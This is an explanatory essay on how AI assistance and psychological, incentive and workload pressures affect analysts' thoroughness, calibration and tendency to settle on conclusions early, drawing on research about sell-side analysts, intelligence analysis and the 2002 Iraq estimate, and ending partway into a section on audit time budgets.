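# How AI assistance affects analysts' care, judgement and readiness to conclude

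## What do care, good judgement and a premature conclusion mean in analytic work?

Analysts turn incomplete evidence into a conclusion, forecast or recommendation that someone else acts on. They work in finance, intelligence, consulting, audit, government and data science, usually to a deadline, so they have to decide when to stop gathering evidence. Many now use AI systems built on large language models, which are programs that generate text and computer code in reply to written instructions. Researchers have begun to measure whether using these systems makes analysts more or less careful, and their findings depend a good deal on what they count as care.

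A sell-side analyst works at a brokerage or bank and publishes company research for investors. The analyst might, for example, forecast that a retailer will earn $2.40 a share next year, after reading the accounts, talking to managers who have an interest in sounding optimistic, estimating costs and building a spreadsheet. Investors buy or sell based on the forecast. Some months later the company reports its actual earnings, and everyone can see how far off the forecast was.

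Intelligence analysts rarely get such a clear test. They may have to judge whether a foreign government is building a weapon when some of their sources are lying and the truth may not come out for years. One well-known failure is the October 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which preceded the 2003 war and a fruitless search for the weapons. According to the National Intelligence University, the estimate included statements of confidence without explaining them. That failure and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress in 2004 to require reviews of whether analysts express their uncertainty properly.

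A judgement call is an analytic decision on which competent people could defensibly choose differently. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes an example from a recent experiment, in which an evaluator assesses whether an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative worked. The evaluator has to choose between measuring crop yield per hectare and yield per dollar spent. If the advice leads farmers to buy a lot of fertiliser, the programme could look good on the first measure and poor on the second, and neither measure is wrong. Other judgement calls in the same evaluation include how to compare farms and which farms to count.

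### Thoroughness and the premature conclusion

Thoroughness is how much relevant evidence and how many alternative explanations and checks went into an analysis. Under *Analytic Standards* (2015), the official rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for US intelligence agencies, analysts should use all the relevant information available, address critical gaps in it and assess plausible alternative hypotheses. They should also name the signs that would change their judgement.

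Researchers mostly measure thoroughness by counting the sources an analyst opened, the alternatives they wrote down, the minutes they spent and the checks that software logged. These counts are crude, because ten news stories that copy one press release amount to one source, and an analyst may take longer because they are confused. A planted error gives firmer evidence, because the researcher knows what a check would have found. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, recommend experiments of this kind to track whether people verify what an AI tells them.

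ODNI also requires analysis to reach its readers in time for them to act on it, so more checking is not always better. A conclusion is premature only if the analyst settled on it when another check would still have helped the person relying on it enough to justify the extra time and effort.

Suppose a fund is about to buy shares based on the retailer forecast. Rechecking the lease costs would take an afternoon of the analyst's time, which is worth $1,000. If there is a 2% chance that the check finds a mistake and saves the fund $200,000, the check is worth $4,000, and sending the report without it is premature. If the chance is 0.2%, the check is worth $400, and the analyst should send the report without rechecking.

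On this definition, whether a conclusion is premature depends on what a check was worth at the time, so a premature conclusion can turn out to be true and one reached with every reasonable check can turn out to be false. Outside an experiment nobody knows the 2%, which makes prematurity hard to prove in any single case. It is easier to argue when the analyst skipped a check that would have taken very little effort or when the answer mattered a great deal. People also settle early for psychological reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

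### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely an analyst's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Claims made at 80% should prove true about 80% of the time. To measure it, a researcher groups an analyst's claims by stated probability and compares each group with what happened. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) did this with 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time.

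Brier also proposed a score that forecasters still use. In its usual modern form, it is the average, over all the claims, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

Suppose an analyst says 90% on claims that come true 70% of the time. For the 70% that come true, the gap between forecast and outcome is 0.1, which squares to 0.01. For the other 30%, the gap is 0.9, which squares to 0.81. The average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If the analyst had said 70% each time, the average would have been 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who says 50% to everything also scores 0.25, so this analyst's overconfidence has cancelled out the value of knowing that the claims were more likely true than false.

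In general, if an analyst states probability p on claims that come true with frequency q, the average score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for bad calibration, here 0.04, and it vanishes only when p equals q. Exaggerating therefore never pays in the long run, which was Brier's purpose in designing the score. (Brier's own version adds up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice as large. A constant forecast of 30% when it rains on three days out of ten scores 0.42 on that scale and 0.21 on the modern one.)

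The second term is the error that remains when the analyst cannot tell the true claims from the false ones. A second analyst might split the same claims into two equal groups, give 90% to each claim in one and 50% to each claim in the other, and find that those shares of each group are true. That analyst is no better calibrated than the one who says 70% throughout, but scores 0.17 and is far more useful. An analyst can be well calibrated and still know very little about the particular case.

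Many analysts never state a probability. An earnings forecast is usually a single number, so researchers measure forecast error, the distance between the forecast and the reported figure. If the retailer earns $2.10, the error is 30 cents. This measures how accurate the analyst was, but not how sure. Intelligence analysts use words tied to probability ranges. On ODNI's scale, "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. ODNI separates this likelihood from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgement, and forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Calibration here concerns the stated probability.

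### Three forms of AI assistance

The simplest form of AI assistance is a chat assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude. The analyst types a question or pastes in a document, reads the reply and uses whatever seems useful in their work. A second form is built into software the analyst already uses, such as a market-data terminal, a spreadsheet or a document database. It searches and summarises the material in that software.

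An AI agent goes further and carries out a multi-step task itself. Given a data file and a question, it can write the code for an analysis, run it, fix what fails and report a result. Anthropic found a clear division of labour among users of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that analysis is divided in a similar way, with the agent writing the code and running the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. In practice, experts can easily hand over those decisions without noticing. An evaluator who asks an agent whether the farm programme worked, without naming a measure, has left the agent to choose between hectares and dollars.

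The three forms also differ in how much time and effort it takes to check an answer. With a chat reply, the analyst may have to search for a source. A summary inside a platform may link to the filing it came from. An agent's answer can rest on hundreds of lines of code that the analyst did not write, and reading them properly may take longer than the agent took to produce them.

### Deference, over-reliance and automation bias

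Suppose an AI summary gives the retailer's sales growth as 12%, but the annual report, which the analyst also has open, gives 9%. An analyst who copies the 12% has deferred to the AI, which means adopting its choice, whether or not that choice is wrong. The analyst has also over-relied on the AI, which means accepting a wrong output that they could have caught. If the summary had given 9%, copying it would have been deference but not over-reliance.

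Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. An analyst who had worked out 9% and then replaced it with the AI's 12% would be showing a symptom, but a single slip cannot establish the bias. The term comes from research on older automation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on automated advice in hiring, quotes a standard definition in which the machine's cue becomes a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People then miss problems that the machine failed to flag, or follow its advice when it is wrong. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians dropped their own correct decisions for its wrong advice in 6% of cases. The rate may differ for analysts. *Artificial intelligence, bias and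 clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept the system's guidance and stop searching for confirming evidence, which is close to a premature conclusion caused by a machine.

It can still be sensible to follow an AI that is usually right. In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no questions, the AI gets 90 right and the analyst, working alone, gets 75. They agree on 75 of the questions and are both right on 70 of those. Of the 25 on which they disagree, the AI is right on 20 and the analyst on five. An analyst who always follows the AI gets 90 right but accepts all ten of its errors, and a researcher who simply counted accepted errors would record ten cases of over-reliance. Yet without some sign of which of the AI's answers are wrong, the analyst could not do better with any other policy.

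In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formally separate reliance, which is how often a person goes with the AI when the two disagree, from the person's ability to tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice. In the example, an analyst who could spot exactly the five bad cases would override the AI five times and score 95. An analyst who overrides it five times at random will on average pick one bad case and four good ones and score 87, which is worse than always following the AI. Both analysts follow the AI equally often, and Guo and colleagues call the eight-point difference between their scores discrimination loss.

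*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports that a person with an automated aid generally performs somewhere between the person alone and the aid alone. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working separately. Checking the AI's work is valuable when it helps the analyst tell right answers from wrong ones. It is also more valuable when the AI's rare errors are the ones with serious consequences, which a simple count of right answers ignores.

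A high rate of agreement with an AI does not by itself show a fault. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance and finds that they count different things. If a person starts with a wrong answer, receives wrong advice and stays wrong, one common method scores this as over-reliance, while another leaves the case out because the AI changed nothing. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and in most of them the participants answered before seeing the AI's advice. If an analyst opens the AI's draft before forming a view, there is no first answer to compare with the final one.

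All these measures need a correct answer, and the farm evaluation has none for whether to compare yield per hectare or yield per dollar. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, point out that the standard approach to over-reliance assumes a ground truth, which judgement calls lack. If the agent prefers yield per dollar and the evaluator goes along, the evaluator has deferred, but there was no wrong output to catch. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging such cases by outcomes, so that a person over-relied if they used the AI and did not get the result they wanted. This seems to give luck too much weight, because a drought can follow a sensible recommendation without making the evaluator's use of AI a mistake. Even without an error, deference on a judgement call may matter to a client who pays for the evaluator's experience and gets the agent's preference instead.

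### Output, understanding and confidence

Without AI, the quality of a report is a fair guide to how well its writer understands the subject. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues that AI breaks this link. A novice can now hand in work that looks like an expert's because the AI system supplies part of the competence, and may then judge their own ability by the quality of that work. Reading a fluent explanation also feels much like understanding it, so confidence can rise with the output while understanding stays the same. Readers can also misjudge the work because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, people mistake stylistic polish for reliability.

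There is some direct evidence that people can produce more work without understanding it better. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use the same AI agent on a data-science hiring test from a large US company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more likely to finish less of the test in order to break the task into parts and scrutinise the agent's work. The group was small, and participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may have delegated more. A randomised study that Riva and colleagues describe avoids this self-selection, though its participants were software developers. The 52 developers learned a new programming library, and those with AI help averaged about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it.

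Confidence can also change independently of care and judgement. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong.

Each of the three therefore needs its own test. A grader can score the report. To test understanding, someone has to take the AI away and ask the analyst to explain the work or find an error in it. To test confidence, the analyst has to record it as a probability before the outcome is known. Koch expects the three to match more closely in people who have real expertise or regular outside feedback. If so, a sell-side analyst, whose forecasts can be checked against the company's results every few months, should have some protection that an intelligence analyst lacks. However, Koch's evidence comes mainly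 from logic problems, mathematics tutoring and surveys of office workers.

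## Why do analysts settle on an answer early, even without AI?

An analyst can use the same calculation as in the retailer example to decide how many checks to make. Suppose a consultant's favoured answer has a 30% chance of being wrong. An error would cost the client 100 hours of wasted work, and a four-hour check would catch half of all errors. The check is therefore worth

0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15 hours

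to the client. It costs four, so a consultant who stops without it has stopped too early. With the other figures unchanged, the check is worth making as long as the chance of error is above 8%.

If the check finds nothing, the chance of error falls from 30% to about 18%, so the next check is worth less. A second check that catches half of the remaining errors is worth about nine hours, a third just under five, and a fourth about two and a half, which is less than the time it takes. The consultant should therefore stop after three clean checks. This assumes that each check looks for errors in a new way, because someone who rereads the same spreadsheet will probably miss the same mistakes.

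In practice the consultant has to guess these numbers, and bases the guess about the chance of error on their own confidence. Someone who puts that chance at 5% when it is really 30% will value the first check at two and a half hours and skip it. Much of the psychology of early conclusions concerns why people underestimate their chance of error. Incentives also matter, because the analyst does the checking while the client gets most of the benefit.

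### The first answer that seems good enough

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, introduced the word *satisficing* for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A homeowner who decides to take the first offer above $400,000 is satisficing, and this can be a sensible way to sell a house. Simon used the term to describe how people make decisions when they have limited time and ability to calculate.

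Richards Heuer, who worked at the CIA, applied the idea to intelligence in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter *Strategies for Analytical Judgment*, he argues that most intelligence analysis is close to satisficing. The analyst picks the explanation that looks most likely, sorts the evidence by whether it supports that explanation, and accepts the explanation if the fit is reasonable. A careful analyst then takes a quick look at the alternatives. This is Heuer's informed judgment, based on his own experience and conversations with analysts, and he gives no measure of how often analysts work this way.

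The method can go wrong even when all the evidence is accurate, because evidence that fits the favoured explanation may fit the others equally well. In Heuer's example, a doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but it does little to identify the illness. Military movements can likewise precede an attack or be part of a bluff.

Suppose an analyst thinks an attack and a bluff are equally likely. Tanks move towards the border before 90% of attacks and in 80% of bluffs, so seeing them raises the chance of an attack only from 50% to 53%. Field hospitals appear before 60% of attacks but in only 10% of bluffs, so seeing them alone would raise the chance from 50% to 86%. An analyst who thinks only about the attack may find the tanks more convincing, since tanks move before nearly every attack. To see that the hospitals are stronger evidence, the analyst has to ask what a bluff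 would look like.

Analysts can also settle on an answer early because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing belief and to give it more weight. Heuer illustrates this with an experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason gave 29 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them. They could propose as many other sequences as they liked, and he told them whether each one fitted. Someone who suspected "ascending even numbers" would typically try 8, 10, 14, hear that it fitted and grow more confident. The actual rule was any three ascending numbers, and a single try with ascending odd numbers would have shown that the numbers didn't have to be even. Only six of the 29 people were right the first time they announced an answer, and none of the 51 people in a later repetition by other researchers were.

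Wason's puzzle somewhat exaggerates the danger, because almost any guess about 2, 4, 6 will find support. But Heuer thought that intelligence analysts often face evidence that would also support almost any guess. Analysts have a further difficulty. A single contrary fact can rule out a guess in Wason's puzzle, but it rarely rules out an explanation of what a foreign government is doing. It only makes the explanation less likely, so an analyst who wants to keep it usually can.

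### First figures and first impressions

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting figure. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. An analyst who starts from last year's forecast has a much better reason to stay near it, so it is hard to tell from the new forecast alone whether the analyst has adjusted too little.

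*Behavioral Biases of Analysts and Investors* (Hirshleifer, 2020) describes a study of more than 1.6 million observations of sell-side analysts and the companies they followed from 1984 to 2017. The researchers measured an analyst's first impression of a company by how well its shares had done, after adjusting for normal returns, in the year before the analyst's first forecast. Analysts who started after a good year issued higher forecasts than their colleagues, and the difference lasted 36 months on average. This effect is broader than anchoring on a number, and share performance is only a stand-in for what the analyst thought at the time.

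Analysts also adjust their short-term forecasts too little when news arrives. Ke (2024), in *Analysts' Belief Formation in Their Own Words*, used the text of more than 1.1 million research reports to identify the information behind changes in earnings forecasts. For five of six kinds of information, short-term forecasts moved in the right direction but not far enough. Long-term forecasts moved too far in response to some kinds, including news about management and the wider economy. So besides holding on to old answers, analysts can settle on a new conclusion too soon by reacting too strongly to a good story.

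People differ in how much they mind not having an answer, and circumstances change this too. Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster call the desire for any definite answer the *need for closure*. In their 1996 account, a person with a strong need for closure seizes on early information that offers an answer, then freezes on that answer and ignores what comes later. In earlier experiments, Kruglanski and Tallie Freund found that people under time pressure relied more on the first things they learned about a job candidate. They relied on this early information less when they expected others to evaluate their judgement. These were laboratory exercises, but analysts often work under time pressure and receive their evidence a piece at a time.

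Receiving evidence gradually may make it harder to interpret, even without a deadline. Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed people blurred pictures that slowly came into focus. Those who started with a very blurred picture needed a clearer image to recognise it than those who started with a less blurred one, apparently because they held on to wrong early guesses. An analyst who has followed a crisis since the first rumours may therefore be slower to see what is happening than a colleague who reads the whole file later.

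### More material and more confidence

Gathering more information can make an analyst more confident without making the answer better. Heuer's chapter *Do You Really Need More Information?* describes an experiment in which Paul Slovic asked eight experienced horse-race handicappers to choose the most useful items from a list of 88 facts about each horse, such as the weight it would carry and the jockey's record. They then predicted the results of 40 past races, with the names removed, first using their top five items, then 10, 20 and 40.

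Their average accuracy stayed the same as they received more information. Two of the eight improved, three got worse and three stayed the same, but all eight became steadily more confident. Their confidence matched their accuracy with five items, but they were overconfident with 40. In a similar study by Stuart Oskamp, 32 psychologists read a case file in four instalments and answered 25 questions about the person after each one. Their confidence rose strongly, while their accuracy hardly changed.

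In terms of the stopping rule, the extra items helped the handicappers catch almost no errors but still lowered their estimate of their chance of being wrong. An analyst who reads another 20 documents on the same point can be in the same position. They may work for days and still stop too early, because they never made the one check that could have changed the answer. Heuer warns against taking the experiments at face value, since new information does help when it corrects a fact the judgement depends on or changes the analyst's understanding of how the situation works.

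### Forecasts late in the day

Sell-side analysts sometimes publish forecasts for several companies in one day. Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues (2019) found in *Decision fatigue and heuristic analyst forecasts* that an analyst's forecasts became less accurate as the number already issued that day increased. They attribute this to decision fatigue, a decline in the quality of people's decisions after they have made many.

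The 2018 working-paper version covers 386,924 annual earnings forecasts from 2002 to 2015. The researchers compared each analyst's error with the median error of analysts who covered the same company at about the same time, so that a run of difficult companies would not be mistaken for fatigue. On average, accuracy fell by 0.089 standard deviations between the first forecast of the day and the second.

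Analysts also relied more on rules of thumb. Between the first forecast and the second, the chance that an analyst reissued an old forecast rose by 6.4 percentage points. The chance of herding, defined here as issuing a forecast between the analyst's previous figure and the consensus, rose by 2.3 points. Analysts were hardly more likely to round to the nearest five cents. Reissuing an old forecast is reasonable if nothing has changed, but the loss of accuracy suggests that some of these analysts should have looked again. Investors seem to allow for this, since share prices reacted less to revisions that came after several others.

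The effect is smaller when Hirshleifer and colleagues compare only forecasts that the same analyst issued on the same day, with an estimated fall of roughly 0.05 standard deviations from the first forecast to the second. A similar model that compares all analysts gives an effect more than three times as large, so much of the raw pattern reflects which analysts publish several forecasts a day and on which days. About two-thirds of the forecasts were the analyst's only one that day, so they cannot contribute to the same-day comparison.

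The evidence that accuracy declines is stronger than the evidence that decision fatigue causes it. The order of the forecasts was not random, and analysts may have started with the companies they had the best information on. The researchers could not fully rule this out, though the results barely changed when they removed forecasts that closely followed an earnings announcement. They also had to assume that analysts publish forecasts in the order they work on them. The theory behind decision fatigue is also disputed, because a large 2016 replication across many laboratories found no discernible effect.

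### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

In an October 2002 estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and probably had stocks of chemical ones. All three judgements were wrong. The presidential WMD Commission published its findings on the failure in 2005, and its *Case Study* on Iraq shows in unusual detail which alternatives the analysts neglected.

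The nuclear judgement rested mainly on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA believed they were for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely to be casings for small artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The rocket explanation was right, and both agencies argued for it in the estimate itself.

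The CIA failed to test that explanation properly. Iraq's existing rocket was probably a copy of the Italian Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications and comparing them with the tubes. According to the WMD Commission, the agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. If an analyst puts the chance of error at zero, the stopping rule gives every check a value of zero, however easy the check is and however much depends on the answer. This check required a set of rocket specifications, and the estimate's readers were deciding whether to go to war.

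The tubes had the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions as those in the rockets that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996. The Army's specialists in conventional weapons nevertheless called the rocket explanation "highly unlikely", partly because they thought the tube walls were too thick. Their two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, although the Department of Energy had published them a year earlier. CIA analysts became more confident when they heard the Army's view, which they took for an expert check.

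The agencies all agreed, correctly, that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, but this did little to settle the question because the tubes also fitted a rocket. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, some analysts called this a cover story and counted it as further evidence of a nuclear programme. The WMD Commission said they had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved".

The agencies gave even less attention to the possibility that Saddam Hussein had got rid of his weapons, and in 12 years did not produce a single paper examining it. The senior intelligence officer for the region told the WMD Commission that the idea was so far from analysts' understanding of Iraq that it would have been very hard to publish, even as an exercise in arguing the other side. A 2004 Senate inquiry had similarly blamed "groupthink" for analysts' inability to consider that Iraq might have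 disarmed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *What other inquiries found* (2005).

The assumption was understandable. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than they had believed, and they did not want to be fooled again. Saddam had also obstructed inspectors for years. The WMD Commission accepts that hidden weapons were initially a reasonable hypothesis, and doubts that more imaginative analysis would have uncovered the truth, which perhaps six or seven senior Iraqi officials knew. However, if analysts had seriously discussed disarmament, policymakers would have known that Iraq might have disarmed.

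The analysts expected to find weapons, so they accepted weak evidence of them. Almost all the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who made it up. US defence intelligence circulated nearly 100 reports from him, which could easily look like a large body of evidence. CIA analysts gave the reports too much weight because they matched what the analysts already believed.

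A few days after the estimate came out, the US embassy in Rome received documents about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The CIA took months to examine them. International inspectors recognized them as forgeries as soon as they received copies. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

Haste may have contributed. Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that Congress asked for the estimate only in September 2002, and the WMD Commission thought the rush might have weakened the usual review. Neither inquiry found evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements, but three Democratic senators argued that the administration's public statements had put pressure on analysts. The commission's own account gives the senators some support. The Department of Energy rejected the main evidence for a nuclear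 programme but still agreed that there was one, and its analyst later admitted that the department had not wanted to say otherwise before the war.

The refusal to get the Medusa specifications is a very clear case of premature conclusion, since the analysts had an easy and informative check available. It is harder to say how common such cases are, because governments hold inquiries into failures but rarely into estimates that proved right. Heuer cites a review of intelligence successes in which only three accounts, all from the Second World War, described the analysts' methods in enough detail to be useful. In all three, the analysts had tested competing explanations against each other. That fits Heuer's advice, but three cases are very few, and other analysts may have done the same and still been wrong.

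### When a quick answer is a good one

Decision researchers have long disagreed about mental shortcuts. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler contrast the pessimistic view that shortcuts lead to systematic and serious errors with the reply that ordinary thinking is well suited to handling limited information quickly.

The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders and found that they rarely compared options. An experienced commander recognised the kind of fire, thought of one course of action, imagined how it would play out and went ahead unless a problem came to mind. This is satisficing with a quick check. It works because someone who has seen hundreds of fires usually has a good first idea, and because there is little time to compare options while a building burns.

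Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that simple rules can also be more accurate than elaborate ones. One such rule, take-the-best, is for judging which of two things is greater, such as which of two cities has more people. Someone using it checks the available clues from most to least reliable, stops at the first one that distinguishes the two cities, and ignores the rest. Gigerenzer and his colleagues tried the rule on 20 sets of data. On new cases it was right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. It used an average of 2.4 clues, out of an average of 7.7 available. Regression did better on the data the researchers had used to set it up, but some of the patterns it had picked up there were due to chance.

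Klein and Kahneman, who had started from opposite sides of this argument, agreed in 2009 that expert intuition should be trusted only if the situation contains regular patterns that a person could learn and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An auditor who has examined thousands of similar invoices may well meet both conditions, but intelligence analysts often meet neither. As Heuer points out, they get little systematic feedback, and when a prediction comes true they often cannot tell whether it did so for the reasons they gave.

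Sell-side analysts are somewhere in between. They soon learn what a company earned, and Ke finds that they pay more attention to particular kinds of information, such as profitability, when these better predict future earnings, as one would expect of people who economise sensibly on effort. Yet the first impressions that Hirshleifer describes last three years on average, through many earnings announcements, so regular feedback does not seem to be enough to remove them.

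Stopping early can also be right for someone with no special intuition, if a mistake would do the client little harm. If the client can easily reverse the decision, it may be more efficient to act and see what happens. Slovic's handicappers would have lost no accuracy by stopping at five facts, and their confidence would have been better justified.

Outsiders find it hard to tell a sound quick judgement from a lazy one. The CIA's *Thinking and Writing* retells the story of experts who agreed that a supposedly ancient sculpture was a fake but could not explain how they knew. A client given such a judgement has no reasoning to examine, and the expert's confidence is a poor guide, given how easily the handicappers' confidence rose. The best evidence is the expert's track record of quick answers to similar questions.

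## Who rewards analysts for speed, and who pays when they are wrong?

In the earlier example, the consultant's first four-hour check was worth 15 hours to the client, who stood to lose 100 hours to an error. The consultant loses much less if the answer is wrong, perhaps a day or so of unpaid rework. If the consultant bears only a tenth of the cost, the same check is worth

0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5 hours

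to them. It still takes four, so they skip a check the client would want, even if they know exactly how likely they are to be wrong.

The first check takes four hours and is worth 15 to the client, so the consultant would have to bear at least 27% of the loss from an error to find it worthwhile. The third check takes as long but is worth just under five hours to the client, so the share is about 83%. A penalty for errors can therefore be large enough to get the first check done but too small for the other two. Rewards for finishing early make checking even less worthwhile, because they give the analyst more to lose from each hour spent on it.

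### Being first with a forecast

Sell-side analysts often revise their forecasts within a day of a company's earnings announcement. Their employers earn commissions when investors trade, and a forecast published while investors are deciding what to do can bring in trades that a better forecast published a week later would miss.

Investors seem to value speed. According to *Information Interpretation or Information Discovery*, they value analysts' revisions made soon after a company's disclosures more than later ones. In *Following the leader*, Cooper, Day and Lewis (2001) found that analysts who tended to revise first moved share prices more than those who followed.

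It is less clear whether investors are right to value speed so highly. Clement and Tse (2003), in *Do investors respond to analysts' forecast revisions...?*, found that share prices responded more to forecasts released early in the year than their accuracy justified. Investors may overrate these forecasts, or they may find early information useful even when it is rough. Huang (2022), in *The Value of Analyst Forecast Revisions*, gives some support to the second explanation. Analysts' combined revisions after an earnings announcement predicted later share returns much better than the size of the earnings surprise did, mainly when the surprise was large. An investor who acted quickly on the revisions could have gained, partly at the expense of slower investors, so speed is worth more to the individual client than to investors as a whole.

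Analysts find it harder to be both fast and careful when several companies they cover report on the same day. Driskill, Kirk and Tucker (2020), in *Concurrent Earnings Announcements and Analysts' Information Production*, found that these analysts were less likely to issue a prompt forecast for the next quarter, slower to issue recommendations, and less likely to ask questions on the companies' conference calls. Those who did issue prompt forecasts were less thorough when more companies reported that day. Analysts gave their limited attention to companies that investors already had plenty of information about, and neglected those where their work would have added most.

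Analysts' workloads have also grown. *Why and How Do Analysts Make Multiple Forecasts in a Day?* (Lin and Zhang, 2024) found that the average analyst issued 27 annual earnings forecasts in 2002 and 49 in 2022, because analysts covered more companies and updated each forecast more often. The share of forecasts issued on the same day as another by the same analyst rose from 40% to 60%. Forecasts issued in batches tend to be less accurate, as the research on decision fatigue also found.

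Lin and Zhang attribute nearly 78% of these batched forecasts to circumstances analysts have little control over, such as same-day announcements. That figure probably overstates the pressure on analysts because it includes industry reports, which they can plan and may have worked on for weeks. About a third of the batched forecasts came out in the same second as another forecast for the same industry. When analysts had more choice, they were less likely to batch forecasts for the companies that mattered most to their careers, so investors in smaller companies are more likely to get the rushed work.

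### What brokerages reward

In *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?*, Groysberg, Healy and Maber (2011) studied a major investment bank's pay records for 1988 to 2005 and found no sign that analysts with more accurate earnings forecasts earned more. Analysts whom professional investors had voted All-Stars in a magazine poll earned 61% more than their colleagues, after allowing for other differences. Pay also rose by 7% for each million dollars the bank earned from issuing shares or bonds for the companies an analyst covered.

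The bank's 2005 evaluation booklet recorded how many forecast revisions and notes each analyst issued, how many client meetings they held (140 a year on average), and the returns on their share recommendations. Interviews at 11 large banks indicated that few formally tracked forecast accuracy when setting pay. At a bank that did not, an analyst who spent an afternoon improving a forecast would get no direct credit for it, but could have used the time to publish another note.

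Analysts at the bank who made unusually large errors were more likely to move to a less prestigious firm or disappear from the forecasting database. Groysberg and colleagues conclude that very bad forecasts raise the risk of dismissal, but ordinary differences in accuracy do not affect pay. This gives analysts a reason to avoid very bad forecasts but little reason to improve adequate ones. Data from a second prestigious bank gave similar results, though smaller brokerages may work differently. Most of the records also predate a 2003 settlement with US regulators that was meant to separate research from investment banking.

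Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed the careers of about 12,000 analysts from 1983 to 2000. Extremely inaccurate analysts were 62% more likely than others to move down to a less prestigious brokerage, and extremely accurate ones were 52% more likely to move up. Among equally accurate analysts, optimistic ones, who often forecast above the consensus (the average of analysts' forecasts), were 90% more likely to move up. Accuracy did less to protect analysts from moving down when they covered companies whose shares their employer was selling. It also mattered less for careers in the late 1990s, when share prices were booming.

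Optimistic analysts may have differed in other ways, so the 90% figure does not prove that brokerages deliberately rewarded optimism. However, accuracy mattered less when the analyst's employer had shares to sell, which is hard to explain if brokerages wanted only good forecasts. Investors who bought at inflated prices paid for the errors, while the brokerage kept its fees.

Career risk also gives analysts a reason to stay close to the consensus. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over forecasts that departed from the consensus, even when accuracy was the same. A new analyst whose research points to $2.00 a share when the consensus is $2.40 therefore risks their job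 by publishing that figure. Publishing $2.35 is safer, but it removes much of the reason to do the research.

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones, and that analysts with more experience or a better record were more likely to be bold. Analysts may depart from the consensus mainly when they know something, so a nervous beginner would not necessarily improve by being bolder. An analyst with nothing to add should probably stay near the consensus.

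Herding can still harm investors who rely on the consensus, because they may mistake ten similar forecasts for ten independent opinions. In *Classifying Forecasts*, Drake, Moon and Warren sorted forecast revisions into five types by how analysts had used public information. The consensus was more accurate when the mix of types was wider, even though the forecasts differed more.

### Time budgets in audit

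Auditors check a company's accounts so that investors and lenders can rely on them, but the company pays the fee. The audit firm sets a budget of hours for each part of the work. According to *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe* (Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues, 2002), meeting these budgets is an important consideration in promotion. An auditor who is running late can ask for more time, work extra hours without recording them, or sign off a procedure without completing it (premature sign-off).

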